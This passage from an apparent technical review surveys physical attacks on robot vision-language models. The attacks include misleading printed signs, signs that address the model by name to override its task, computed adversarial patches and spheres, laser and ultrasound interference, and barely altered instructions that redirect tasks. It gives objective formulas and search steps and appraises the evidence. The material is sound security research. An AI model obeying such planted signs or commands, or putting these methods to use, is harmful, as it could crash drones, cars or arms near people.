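| Emergency landing by drone | Choose the crowded roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Search for a police car by drone | Pick a civilian car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
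| Driving, from real street photographs | Take a different action | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign on the obstacle | Drive on | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Small robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | Drive on | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The attack on the police-car search uses a false label, while the attack on driving uses written orders. The landing sign falls between the two because it describes the roof as safe but doesn't order the drone to land.

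InternVL, an open model, was harder to attack than GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is more vulnerable on new images because it reads text better. InternVL also made more mistakes without a sign, so its 51.3% on the driving task is only 18 points higher than its result without one.

The headline figures for CHAI differ between sources. Burbano and colleagues claim up to 95.5% for the police-car search in their introduction, but their results table gives averages of 92.0% and 92.5% on the images used in the search. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues' *CHAI* (2026), a set of slides from an April 2026 conference, gives a maximum of 92%. For drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives 68.1%, whereas the paper gives 72.8%.

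Only the landing attack was measured in a closed loop, in a simulated city. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. For the small robotic car, the researchers put a second vehicle in its path, so the correct command was to stop. They describe success as a collision, but calculated the rates from photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting. UC Santa Cruz reports that the printed signs overrode the car's navigation, but gives no separate rate for completed drives.

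The car's control photographs had no sign, not even a blank one, so some of the effect could come from an unfamiliar sheet of paper. The model's explanations make that unlikely. GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide if it moved forward, then used the sign's text to conclude that moving forward was safe. As in the sorting study, the sign worked because the model gave it more weight than other evidence it had already taken into account.

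### How much the look of a sign matters

In one street scene, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to go, but drove on when the same words appeared in different colours. Burbano and colleagues also measured the effect of wording and colour on GPT-4o by leaving out one part of the search at a time.

| Task | Colours searched, poor wording | Wording from the search, plain colours | Both |
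|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Driving, order to proceed | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |

They conclude that wording matters more than colour. This clearly holds for the police car, where no choice of colours could make the wrong words work. For landing, adding the search for colours seems to raise success by 47 points, far more than better wording did. Some of that gain may come from better wording, though, because the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list, while the full search also selected the best phrase. Testing the winning phrase in black and white would show how much colour adds.

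Nobody has a good explanation for the effect of colour. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the model is a "black box" whose answers vary for reasons the team is still trying to understand. A defender therefore can't assume that a sign is harmless because a similar-looking one failed.

### Whether the attacker must know the task

CHAI's attacker knows a great deal about the robot, and an older method requires even more knowledge. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) gave a language model an image, a question about it and the correct answer. The model then chose a misleading word and placed it on a suitable surface, such as a wall or shirt. They found that words work best when they are a plausible answer to the question, fit the scene and appear near the object being asked about. For example, writing "gray" close to a white towel makes a model more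 likely to get the towel's colour wrong.

SceneTAP raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong answers from 15.8% to 33.8% on average across six question sets. The tests used questions about pictures, and no robot acted on the answers. When Burbano and colleagues adapted SceneTAP to their robots, it succeeded on GPT-4o in 77% of police-car images but only 6% of landing images.

Tailoring a sign to one exact view has limited benefit. Burbano and colleagues also designed a separate CHAI sign for each landing image. These signs succeeded in 84% of the images they were made for but only 48% of new ones, while a sign designed for several images at once succeeded in 73% and 71%, respectively. The general sign is therefore the better choice for an attacker when the drone might approach from any direction.

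*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know what the user asked. The attacker writes an instruction that addresses the system by name and tells it to abandon its task and give a fixed answer. In a small demonstration, four models all followed a written instruction that used the right name and ignored one that used the wrong name. Only two followed an instruction that used no name.

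Without contact with the target, the attacker generates about 100 such messages, keeps the one that a separate model reads most reliably in pictures, and puts it where another model's attention is usually strongest. Ling and colleagues tried the attack on ten models with questions, planning tasks and navigation in two simulators. It succeeded at least 70% of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model and test, but never more than 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a real ground vehicle that sent its images to a remote server, it succeeded in 80% to 98% of navigation trials, depending on the model.

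An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the word the attacker wanted. If that word is "stop", a navigating robot might have used it without seeing a sign, and the results tables don't report trials without one. The prompts in these tests also named every model Nova. A robot whose prompt contains another name, or none, would probably be harder to command this way.

Distance and angle limited the attack more than lighting did. At one metre, the attack on the real vehicle succeeded in 81% to 99% of trials across six models, but at five metres the range fell to 5% to 36%. Viewed from 60 degrees to the side, the sign worked in 3% to 31% of trials. Ling and colleagues still call the attack "highly robust" to changes in viewpoint. A robot driving towards the sign would get close enough to read it, but one passing at an angle might not.

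An attacker who only wants to stop the robot or make it give a useless answer therefore does not need to know the user's request, because the same message spoils any task. Ling and colleagues still told the language model that wrote their messages what kind of work the system did. Causing a specific wrong action requires more knowledge. To send fruit to the red basket, the attacker has to know that there is a red basket, and the household attack requires a good guess about which objects people will ask for. A visitor who can look around the room could easily do both.

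### Signs that a useful robot has to read

One of the three defences that Samarakoon and colleagues tried was to cover all text in the camera image. This would also stop a robot from finding a warehouse shelf or a medicine by its label. Ling and colleagues describe an assistant that guides people through a shopping centre by reading the shop signs. On public roads, workers may direct traffic with handheld signs, and Burbano and colleagues cite videos of self-driving cars that fail to understand such workers.

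For shelves and medicine, the robot could treat text as information but never as an order. A robot fetching a bottle of tablets needs to know what the bottle contains, and has no reason to obey anything else written on it. This rule would protect against most of the notes on the sorting table, but not against a false label, because the robot would be using the label as intended. If someone had swapped the labels on two bottles, the robot would need other evidence, such as a barcode or a record of where each bottle should be.

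Warning signs, such as a notice that a warehouse aisle is closed, don't fit the rule because they are both information and an order. Burbano and colleagues point out that checking who wrote a sign works only where the robot has a known group of trusted people, as in a household. On a street or in a disaster zone, the person with the most urgent warning may be a stranger. They argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission.

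One way to begin is to let signs make a robot more careful but never less. A sign then couldn't make it drive into an obstacle it has seen or land on a crowded roof. This would block CHAI's most dangerous results, but the robot would also ignore some genuine permission from road workers. It would still be vulnerable to false safety notices, which were among the most effective in the sorting study, and to messages instructing it to stop. Obeying a false warning usually only wastes time, but the delay can do harm if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.

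## Adversarial patches, objects and sensor interference

An adversarial patch is a pattern whose colours an attacker has computed to make the model choose wrong movements when the pattern appears in the camera image. Unlike a written sign, it doesn't depend on the model reading words. The attacker can print it flat or wrap it round an object. Other attackers use light, sound or electromagnetic signals to disturb the camera or microphone without changing the scene.

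### How an attacker computes a patch

Computing a patch resembles training a network, except that the network stays fixed and the picture changes. With white-box access, the procedure is:

1. Choose an objective, a formula whose value falls as the robot's movements get worse.
2. Paste a pattern, at first just random colours, into many recorded camera images and run the model on them.
3. Calculate the gradient, which estimates how the objective would change if each pixel became slightly redder, greener or bluer.
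4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the objective, and go back to step 2.

An adversarial patch has to work in many images because the view changes whenever the robot's arm moves. A printed patch may also appear at an angle in a real camera's image. Taowen Wang and colleagues, who published an early patch attack on vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2024, therefore rotate and skew the patch at random while computing it.

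This search is easier than the search for damaging instructions because a colour can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small step fairly well. GCG has to test its candidates one by one because it can only replace a token with a different one, not adjust it slightly.

### The action-discrepancy objective

The usual objective for fooling an image classifier rewards any answer except the correct one. That suits OpenVLA badly, because even a harmless slip into the neighbouring bin counts as a wrong answer. Taowen Wang and colleagues reward the size of the error instead:

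*L* = Σᵢ (*y*_soft,ᵢ − *y*_far,ᵢ)², where *y*_soft,ᵢ = Σ_b *P*ᵢ(*b* | *x* + δ) · *b*.

Here *x* is the camera image, δ is the patch and *i* is one of the seven numbers that make up a movement. The bins have values *b* from 1/256 to 1, and *P*ᵢ is the probability the model assigns to each bin. The soft action *y*_soft is the probability-weighted average of the bin values, and *y*_far is the end of the range farther from the correct movement. The attacker minimises the average of *L* over many images, which pushes the model's output towards *y*_far.

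Suppose the correct value is 0.3, so the far end is 1. If the model puts all its probability on 0.3, the term is 0.49. If a patch moves all the probability to the next bin, the term falls only to about 0.48. If the patch instead moves half the probability to 0.9, the average rises to 0.6 and the term falls to 0.16.

The researchers computed some patches on a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO-Long, and others on the general OpenVLA, using images of real robots. They tested both kinds in the simulator, on OpenVLA versions trained for each of the four LIBERO suites. The table shows average failure rates for attacks on the three numbers that control the gripper's position. (The 78.8% comes from the comparison by Han and colleagues.)

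| Pattern | Computed on a LIBERO model | Computed on the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Usual classifier objective | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong-direction objective | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Action discrepancy | 100% | 100% |

Both the new objective and the usual one made OpenVLA fail almost every time in the first column, so that result gives little reason to prefer the new one. The difference appears in the second column, where the patch was made using a less closely related model and images that looked nothing like the simulator. Taowen Wang and colleagues also tried pushing the gripper in the wrong direction without aiming for an extreme, but this was less effective than the usual objective in both columns.

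They also tested the attack on a UR10e arm with one webcam, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and moving objects, and report an attack success rate above 43%. Elsewhere they describe this as a 43% rise in failures, but the same sentence calls the simulated result a 100% rise, when failures actually rose from 23.5% to 100%. The 43% may therefore also be the total failure rate rather than the increase. They report no runs on the arm without the patch. If it normally failed as often as OpenVLA does in LIBERO, the patch added about 20 percentage points.

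### Why the patterns look like robot arms

Some of the computed patches look strikingly like the joints of a robot arm, although the objective includes no term for this resemblance. Taowen Wang and colleagues suggest that VLAs rely on the arm's appearance because they learn from a narrow range of robots and camera positions. A patch that resembles part of an arm could then mislead the model about where the robot's gripper is.

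*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) also reports patches that look like robot arms, and attributes the resemblance to the vision encoder in particular. Robot datasets are small, and the arm fills much of the picture in images from a fixed camera. Patches against π0, which learned from wrist-camera images as well from the start, looked less like arms, and π0 resisted them better than OpenVLA did. Both findings fit this explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

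Xu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that each word of the instruction gives to each part of the picture. Random noise in the corner of the image left the weights largely unchanged, but when a computed patch was there, most of the weight moved from the arm and the objects to the patch. So the patch disturbs more than the last step of choosing a bin, though attention weights alone do not establish what caused the wrong movement. A simple control would be to put a photograph of a robot arm in the same place. If the photograph did as much damage as a computed patch, the model would be mistaking pictures of arms for its own arm.

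### Attacking only the encoders

The action-discrepancy attack requires the whole model and, as Han and colleagues note, the correct action for each recorded image. Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) doesn't require the correct actions, and it uses only the VLA's encoders, which turn the picture and the instruction into lists of numbers. The attacker doesn't need the language model that processes those lists and doesn't have to know what kind of robot will carry out the movements.

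The vision encoder divides the picture into *N* squares and produces a list *p*ᵢ for each, while each of the *M* word pieces in the instruction has a list *w*ⱼ. How well a square fits a word shows in the cosine similarity between their lists. EDPA looks for a patch that changes these similarities as much as possible:

*L*_align = (1/*NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(*p*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − cos(*p*′ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)|,

where *p*′ᵢ is the list for the same square once the patch is in the picture. If the square with the bowl had a similarity of 0.8 to the word "bowl" and the patch lowers it to 0.2, that pair contributes 0.6. Some VLAs connect words and pictures poorly in the first place, so EDPA adds a second objective that ignores the words. It rewards a patch for making the new list of each square unlike the old one.

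| Model | No patch | Random noise | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, each from three repetitions. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that also uses a wrist camera. On the original OpenVLA, EDPA caused slightly more failures than the two attacks by Taowen Wang and colleagues, each of which produced a 97.4% failure rate in tests by Xu and colleagues. Access to the encoders was therefore enough to make this model fail almost every time.

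Random noise caused more failures in Xu and colleagues' tests (46.7%) than in the 2024 tests by Taowen Wang and colleagues (28.3%). Patch position probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues chose positions where the patch hid neither the objects nor the robot, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover something important. Compared with random noise, EDPA raised the failure rate by about 53 percentage points for OpenVLA, 50 for OpenVLA-OFT and 27 for π0.

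For the two models with several cameras, the researchers computed a separate patch for each camera and pasted it into that camera's images. A real sticker on the table would change size in the wrist camera's view, and leave it, as the arm moved. The researchers consider pasting a handicap for the attack, since they could not prepare a patch for what each camera would really see, but it could equally have helped by keeping a patch in view at every step. They ran no hardware trials, so the 64.8% and 46.1% figures are weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work.

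"Model-agnostic" describes the method, but the patches differed between models. An attacker would still need the target robot's encoders.

### A patch computed from the start of a run

The earlier attacks also assume that the attacker has images from complete runs of the task. In June 2026, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues limited the attacker to the first few camera frames of a run, after which the attacker must choose one patch and leave it in place for the rest.

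With so few images, the position of the patch matters more. The researchers take the last frame available, find the area to which the words of the instruction give the most attention, and put the patch there. On the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks this worked better than a random position. The objective then has two parts. One moves the attention that belongs to nouns such as "bowl" away from the bowl. The other tries to make the arm's path bend:

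*L*_traj = −Σₜ cos(*d̂*ₜ, *d**),

where *d̂*ₜ is the direction in which the model moves the gripper at frame *t* with the patch present. To find *d**, the attacker imagines the arm continuing from its latest position in many random directions, and picks the one that would put the sharpest bend in its path. Smooth motion is normal for a robot arm, so a sharp bend usually takes it off course. In the first frame with the patch, the direction of movement typically changed by 30 to 60 degrees.

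| Frames seen by the attacker | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action discrepancy (2024) | 24% | 42% | 59% | 56% |
| Partial-observation patch | 59% | 73% | 81% | 81% |

The figures are average failure rates for OpenVLA in simulation. With 30 frames, using either part of the objective alone caused failure rates of 64% to 67%, so both parts contributed. The same method reached a failure rate of 84% with 30 frames against Hume, a VLA with a different design.

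The simulated results include no runs without an attack, so it is hard to say how many of the failures the attacks caused. On LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA failed in 12.0% of runs under the weakest attack in the comparison, yet other teams report that it fails in 46% to 48% of runs on that suite without any attack. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues may have had a more reliable set-up, or they may have counted only runs that the robot completed without an attack. Either way, their percentages can't be compared directly with those of Xu or Taowen Wang.

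The scenario also leaves out the time the attacker needs to compute a patch, which was 47 to 53 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At OpenVLA's speed of about six movements a second, the longest permitted run in LIBERO-Spatial lasts 37 seconds. A simulator can be paused during the computation, but a real robot would have finished before the patch was ready. An attacker targeting a real arm would have to watch one run, print the patch and use it when the robot repeats the task, which is plausible in a factory and less so in a home.

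The hardware results described earlier are the strongest for any printed patch, despite the missing control. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another when the printed patch faced the overhead camera of a ROKAE arm. The attacker in these tests needed access to some of the model's internals, including its attention weights, so the method doesn't apply to a robot whose model is fully closed.

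### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most people would be suspicious of a square of coloured noise beside a robot. DURA, an attack that Han and colleagues presented in August 2026, avoids raising this suspicion and can do so without access to the model's internals.

It relies on a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. DURA starts with a harmless picture, adds some noise, and lets the diffusion model clean it up again. After each cleaning step it changes the result slightly in the attacker's favour:

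*z* ← *u* − *s* · *g*.

Here *u* is the diffusion model's internal code for the cleaned picture, *g* is the direction in which the attacker's objective increases, and *s* is the size of the change. The objective is small when the robot's movements match those the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. At every step, DURA also mixes in some of the code from an undisturbed run to stop the picture from drifting too far from the original.

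With white-box access, *g* is a gradient. Without it, DURA tries *K* random variations of the picture, asks the robot's model for a movement in response to each, and combines the results:

*g* ≈ (*c*/*K*) Σₖ (*L*ₖ − *b*) · εₖ.

εₖ is the random change in variation *k*, *L*ₖ the objective it leads to, *b* a reference level such as the average, and *c* a constant for the current step. A variation that made things worse for the attacker gets a positive weight, and the subtraction in the previous formula moves the picture away from it. A variation that helped pulls the picture towards itself.

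Han and colleagues call this black-box access, but it assumes the attacker has a lot of access. One patch takes about 200,000 requests, and for each the attacker must submit an edited camera image and see the exact movement the model returns. At six movements a second, that would take more than nine hours. An attacker could do this easily with a private copy of an open model, or perhaps with a hosted model that doesn't limit requests, but not just by standing in front of somebody else's robot.

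Black-box patches made OpenVLA fail in 79% to 86% of simulated runs, but π0-FAST failed every run in all four suites, whether or not the attacker had white-box access. Larger patches caused more failures in a white-box test on LIBERO-Spatial. Patches covering at most 1% of the image had a modest effect, while those covering 2% produced a 77% failure rate and those covering 5% produced a 99% failure rate.

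DURA also made the robot perform a specific action chosen by the attacker, in this case freezing. OpenVLA froze in 25.0% of steps without a patch, 67.3% with a black-box patch and 82.0% with a white-box patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the computed pattern causes the freezing, rather than the mere presence of a picture, but their baseline had no picture, so the comparison can't separate the two. They did test a harmless picture when they measured task failure, and the same control would settle the question here.

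The evidence that DURA's patches look natural comes from six automatic measures, including how abruptly the colours change at the edge. The patches scored closer to the untouched scene than three older kinds did, but no people judged them. A natural-looking picture can still attract attention on a workbench where people don't expect one, and the older patches would be no more conspicuous if passers-by took them for artwork.

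### From a flat print to a ball

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put their adversarial pattern on a sphere six centimetres across. Unlike a flat print, which has to face the camera, the sphere looks much the same from every side and can lie anywhere on the table. They tested it on π0 and on RDT, a VLA with 1.2 billion parameters, each controlling a two-armed robot with three cameras.

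Their search doesn't use gradients from the model. It changes every colour value *P* on the sphere at once, each up or down at random, and runs the robot twice:

slope ≈ [*L*(*P* + *c*Δ) − *L*(*P* − *c*Δ)] / (2*c*) · Δ,

where Δ is the list of random ups and downs, *c* the size of the change and *L* the objective. One run uses the changed sphere and the other the exact opposite change. If the robot does worse in the first run, the search moves all the colours that way. A single estimate is crude, because most of the changes had nothing to do with the outcome, but the errors tend to cancel over many repetitions. Testing tens of thousands of colour values one at a time would be hopeless. Even so, the search took about a week on one data-centre graphics card.

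*L* combines three terms: the robot's distance from its normal path, with more weight on the end of the task; whether the task succeeds; and how sharply the gripper changes direction between steps. As printed, the signs of the first two terms would reward the robot for staying on course and succeeding, but the results suggest that the program used the opposite signs. The success term mattered most. Without it, the average drop for RDT in simple scenes was 18.6 points instead of 32.3.

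The table gives success rates averaged across 13 simulated tasks. The harder scenes had random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects.

| Model and scene | No sphere | With sphere | Drop in points | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simple | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, harder | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, simple | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, harder | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

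The headline range of 31.2% to 39.9% is therefore in percentage points. Most importantly, it does not show that the sphere removed about half of the successes in simple scenes and nearly all of them in harder ones.

Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball of the same size. That control matters more here than for most patches, because these models do worse when a scene contains extra objects, and a plain ball would be one. The harder scenes alone, with clutter and unusual lighting, lowered RDT's success by 26 points. The effect of the ball also depended on which cameras could see it. The drop was between 14 and 19 points when only one camera could, and it was larger when the ball was in view of the wrist cameras than when only the overhead camera could see it.

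On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0. Yang and colleagues in one place report these drops as 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the shares of the drop in simulation that remained on the real robot. The share lies between 79% and 84% for all ten combinations of model and task. This is surprisingly even, because with 100 trials per condition, sampling error alone would typically shift each share by 17 points or more. Yang and colleagues don't state how many trials they ran. Another laboratory should repeat the trials before anyone relies on the exact figures.

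### Disturbing the camera and the microphone

An attacker can also leave the scene unchanged and corrupt what the sensor reports about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, a study for the AAAI conference of 2026, took eight such attacks from earlier security research and tried them on four VLAs. Six affect cameras:

- **Laser blinding** floods the light sensor so that it no longer registers differences in brightness.
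- **Light projection** adds a false image to the scene or shines it onto the lens.
- **Laser colour strips** appear because many cameras record an image line by line, so a flickering laser tints some lines and misses others.
- **Electromagnetic colour strips** appear when interference corrupts lines of the image on their way from the camera to the computer, which then decodes the colours of the following lines wrongly.
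- **Electromagnetic truncation** corrupts the positions at which the computer stores the image, so that parts of different frames end up in one picture.
- **Ultrasound blur** shakes the motion sensor of a camera with image stabilisation. The camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture.

The other two attacks affect microphones. High-intensity ultrasound can inaudibly drown out the operator's voice, and a modulated laser or ultrasonic signal can insert a voice command that people nearby don't hear.

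Lu and colleagues simulated some of the camera attacks by shining lasers and projectors at real equipment, recording the patterns, and adding them to the simulator's images with different weights. They reproduced the colour strips, truncated frames and blur from effects described in the original studies. They simulated the microphone attacks by editing the text of the instruction, either replacing it with an empty placeholder or adding a sentence that cancels it and tells the robot to stay still.

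They then aimed real signals at a Franka arm with a fixed camera, a wrist camera and a microphone. They had fine-tuned the models for this test on an hour of demonstrations of moving a block. Each cell below gives the average success rate over the four simulated LIBERO suites, followed by the number of successes in ten hardware trials. For the camera attacks, the simulated rate is for the strongest of three settings.

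| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5%, 5 | 97.1%, 8 | 94.2%, 10 | 85.5%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 47.6%, 0 | 52.8%, 0 | 61.3%, 0 |
| Light projection | 39.3%, 0 | 93.3%, 1 | 91.2%, 1 | 84.2%, 0 |
| Laser colour strips | 5.9%, 0 | 83.0%, 0 | 76.1%, 3 | 77.5%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 46.3%, 0 | 96.1%, 0 | 93.2%, 6 | 84.1%, 0 |
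| Electromagnetic truncation | 2.2%, 0 | 66.4%, 0 | 76.2%, 0 | 76.3%, 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 44.6%, 0 | 61.4%, 1 | 67.9%, 0 |
| Microphone drowned out | 0.1%, 0 | 62.5%, 7 | 18.5%, 0 | 37.6%, 3 |
| False spoken command | 46.8%, 3 | 1.8%, 0 | 78.3%, 9 | 85.5%, 9 |

Lu and colleagues' claim that simulation and hardware results align strongly is fair for the microphone attacks but not for the camera attacks on the three newer models. In simulation, those models completed an average of 74% of their tasks under the strongest interference, but on hardware they completed 12 of 180. Each cell has only ten trials, but a result of 0 out of 10 is still incompatible with a true rate much above 28%.

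The simulation therefore badly underestimated the attacks on the real arm. The real signals may have been stronger than the simulated ones, or may have affected the image in ways that adding a recorded pattern doesn't capture. Models with only an hour of training in the new setting may also be more fragile than models trained thoroughly on LIBERO. The study doesn't separate these explanations. The "substantial resilience" to visual attacks that π0 and π0-FAST showed in simulation is therefore not good evidence that real robots running these models are safe from such attacks.

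Besides failing to finish the task, the arm opened its gripper and dropped the object in some trials, and in others it hit the table or other things, took the wrong object or moved erratically.

Drowning out the microphone effectively removes the instruction, and the results match the earlier experiments with empty instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, π0 completed 4.6% of the tasks, the same figure that Zhan and colleagues found. The false spoken command is a prompt injection delivered through the microphone. OpenVLA-OFT, whose design strengthens the instruction's influence on the model's visual processing, carried out the false command almost every time. π0 and π0-FAST mostly continued with the original task, so on this test the model that follows instructions more closely was less secure.

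None of the camera attacks requires knowledge of the model, and the attacker can switch them on and off. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the type of sensor either, but this is doubtful for some of the attacks, since ultrasound blur needs a camera with image stabilisation and the laser strips need one that records line by line.

### Patterns in front of a robot that drives

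All these attacks targeted arms working at a table, where the camera stays close to the scene and the patch can stay in view for the whole task. A navigating robot sees a printed pattern from changing distances, and the pattern's area in the image falls with the square of the distance. A pattern that covers 5% of the image at one metre covers about 1.3% at two metres and 0.2% at five. In the DURA tests, patches covering 1% or less did little harm.

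If navigation models behaved similarly, a wordless pattern would affect them only while they were near it. Written signs are limited in the same way, as the sign attack of Ling and colleagues on a real ground vehicle weakened sharply between one metre and five. A robot that reconsiders its route at every step may be able to correct a few bad decisions made near the print, unless the print hangs at a junction or beside a drop. An attacker could enlarge the print, but that would make it obvious. An attacker using a laser or a source of interference would instead have to keep it within range of a moving target.

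### Access, placement and transfer compared

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Placement | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action discrepancy (Taowen Wang and colleagues) | The whole model and correct actions | Flat print in view | Over 43% in 100 trials, no clean runs |
| EDPA (Xu and colleagues) | The encoders | Pasted into each camera's image | None |
| Partial observation (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | First frames and some model internals | Flat print facing the camera | 72% → 12% and 58% → 8% success |
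| DURA (Han and colleagues) | The whole model, or about 200,000 requests | Flat picture in view | One arm, no success rate |
| Sphere (Yang and colleagues) | Many simulated runs of the model | Ball anywhere in the workspace | 43.2% → 17.6% and 60.2% → 28.4% success |
| Sensor interference (Lu and colleagues) | Equipment within range of the sensor | No object in the scene | 10 trials per condition |

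There is little evidence that one adversarial pattern can work on many models, which is what an attacker would want if they didn't know which model a robot uses. Taowen Wang and colleagues transferred patches from the general OpenVLA to versions of it trained for LIBERO, which are closely related models. Yang and colleagues used both π0 and RDT in the search for their sphere, so the results on those models don't show whether it works on an unfamiliar one. Han and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS, an attack that computes a patch on an accessible model for use against others, on π0-FAST. With the patch, 26.0% of runs failed, only about five percentage points more than with a harmless picture. Other versions of that attack might do better, but these figures suggest that keeping a model private gives a company some protection against computed patterns.

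A developer gains less from keeping its model private if it built the robot on an open model. Patches computed on the general OpenVLA model still worked on the versions trained further on LIBERO, and EDPA shows that an attacker can compute a patch for OpenVLA using only its encoders. Many developers start from published encoders, so a sensible next experiment would be to compute a patch on a published encoder and test it on a robot whose developer has trained that encoder further. Keeping the model private does not protect the robot's sensors from lasers or ultrasound.

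## Redirecting, freezing or slowing the robot

An attacker who only wants a task to fail doesn't need to control what the robot does instead. The task "put the bowl on the stove" fails if the arm drops the bowl, misses it, takes it to the wrong place, stands still or runs out of time. Almost any large disturbance leads to one of these outcomes, which is why a patch and a suffix of random code could both make OpenVLA fail so often.

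Some attackers want a more specific result. Redirection makes the robot complete a different task, such as putting the bowl on the plate. Freezing makes it stop responding. Delay doesn't change the robot's decision but makes it come too late.

### Dictating one movement

OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens with 256 options each, so it has about 72 quadrillion movements to choose from. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues tried to make it output the ones an attacker had picked. They used GCG to bring the output closer to a chosen movement, not just further from the correct one. For one camera image *o* and instruction *i*, such a search looks for the suffix *s* that minimises

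−Σⱼ log *P*(*a*ⱼ | *o*, *i* ⊕ *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ⱼ₋₁),

where *a*₁ to *a*₇ are the tokens of the chosen movement.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the suffixes made OpenVLA perform the attacker's chosen movements and repeat them over many steps. The attacker added the text only once, at the start, and it kept working as the camera image changed.

The movement an attacker chooses doesn't have to be part of any task the robot has learned. An arm that keeps pushing downwards will hit the table, even if no demonstration included that. But repeating a single movement can't complete a task such as putting a bowl on a plate.

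### Steering a whole run

To put the bowl on the plate, the arm has to reach for it, grasp it, lift it, carry it, line it up and let go. Each stage needs different movements, and the attacker has to cause all of them with one piece of text. If an altered instruction had an independent 90% chance of producing the right behaviour at each of the six stages, the whole sequence would succeed only 53% of the time.

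The camera images are a harder problem for the attacker. To get a single movement, they can tune the text to a known image, but in a full run the later images depend on how the robot has already responded to the text.

In one respect, though, redirection asks less of the text. The robot already knows how to put a bowl on a plate, so the text only has to make it behave as if someone had given that order. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use this in their June 2026 study:

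1. For a set of camera images, they record how the robot would move under the real instruction and under a direct order for the attacker's task.
2. They score slightly altered versions of the real instruction by which of the two movements each one produces.
3. They run the best candidates in the simulator.
4. They add the images from those runs to the set and repeat the search.

The last step deals with the changing pictures, because the search learns from scenes that its own candidates have caused. The main part of the score is

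max(0, *d*_target − *d*_original + μ),

where the two *d*'s are the distances from the candidate's movement to the movements under the attacker's order and the real one, and μ is a safety margin. Lower is better. With μ = 0.1, a candidate at distance 0.3 from the attacker's movement and 0.8 from the original one scores 0. With the distances reversed, it scores 0.6.

The altered instruction must still read as the original command. It cannot name the attacker's target or contain words that correct or override the command, so most of the changes amount to typos.

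For each simulated scene, the researchers chose the attacker's target task before the search began, using only objects and places already in the scene. They then kept the cases in which the robot completed both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of all cases, including those dropped, the attack redirected, assuming one target per scene.

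| Model | Original task, normal instruction | Attacker's task, direct order | Redirected, attackable cases | Redirected, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 42–64% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 64–77% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 84–89% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 41–63% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 70–81% |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 84–90% |
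| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 86–89% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 65–79% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 72–76% |

Competent robots are the easiest to redirect in the last column, because they can do more of the things an attacker might want. Successful attacks changed about three characters on average. (Puthumanaillam and colleagues call their edit counts medians, but a figure such as 3.7 characters can only be a mean.)

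In the attackable cases on OpenVLA, the robot did not complete the original task 94.6% of the time and was fully redirected 91.8% of the time, so it almost never simply failed. This is partly because the search selected instructions that produced the attacker's outcome. An accidental typing error would more likely do nothing or cause an ordinary failure.

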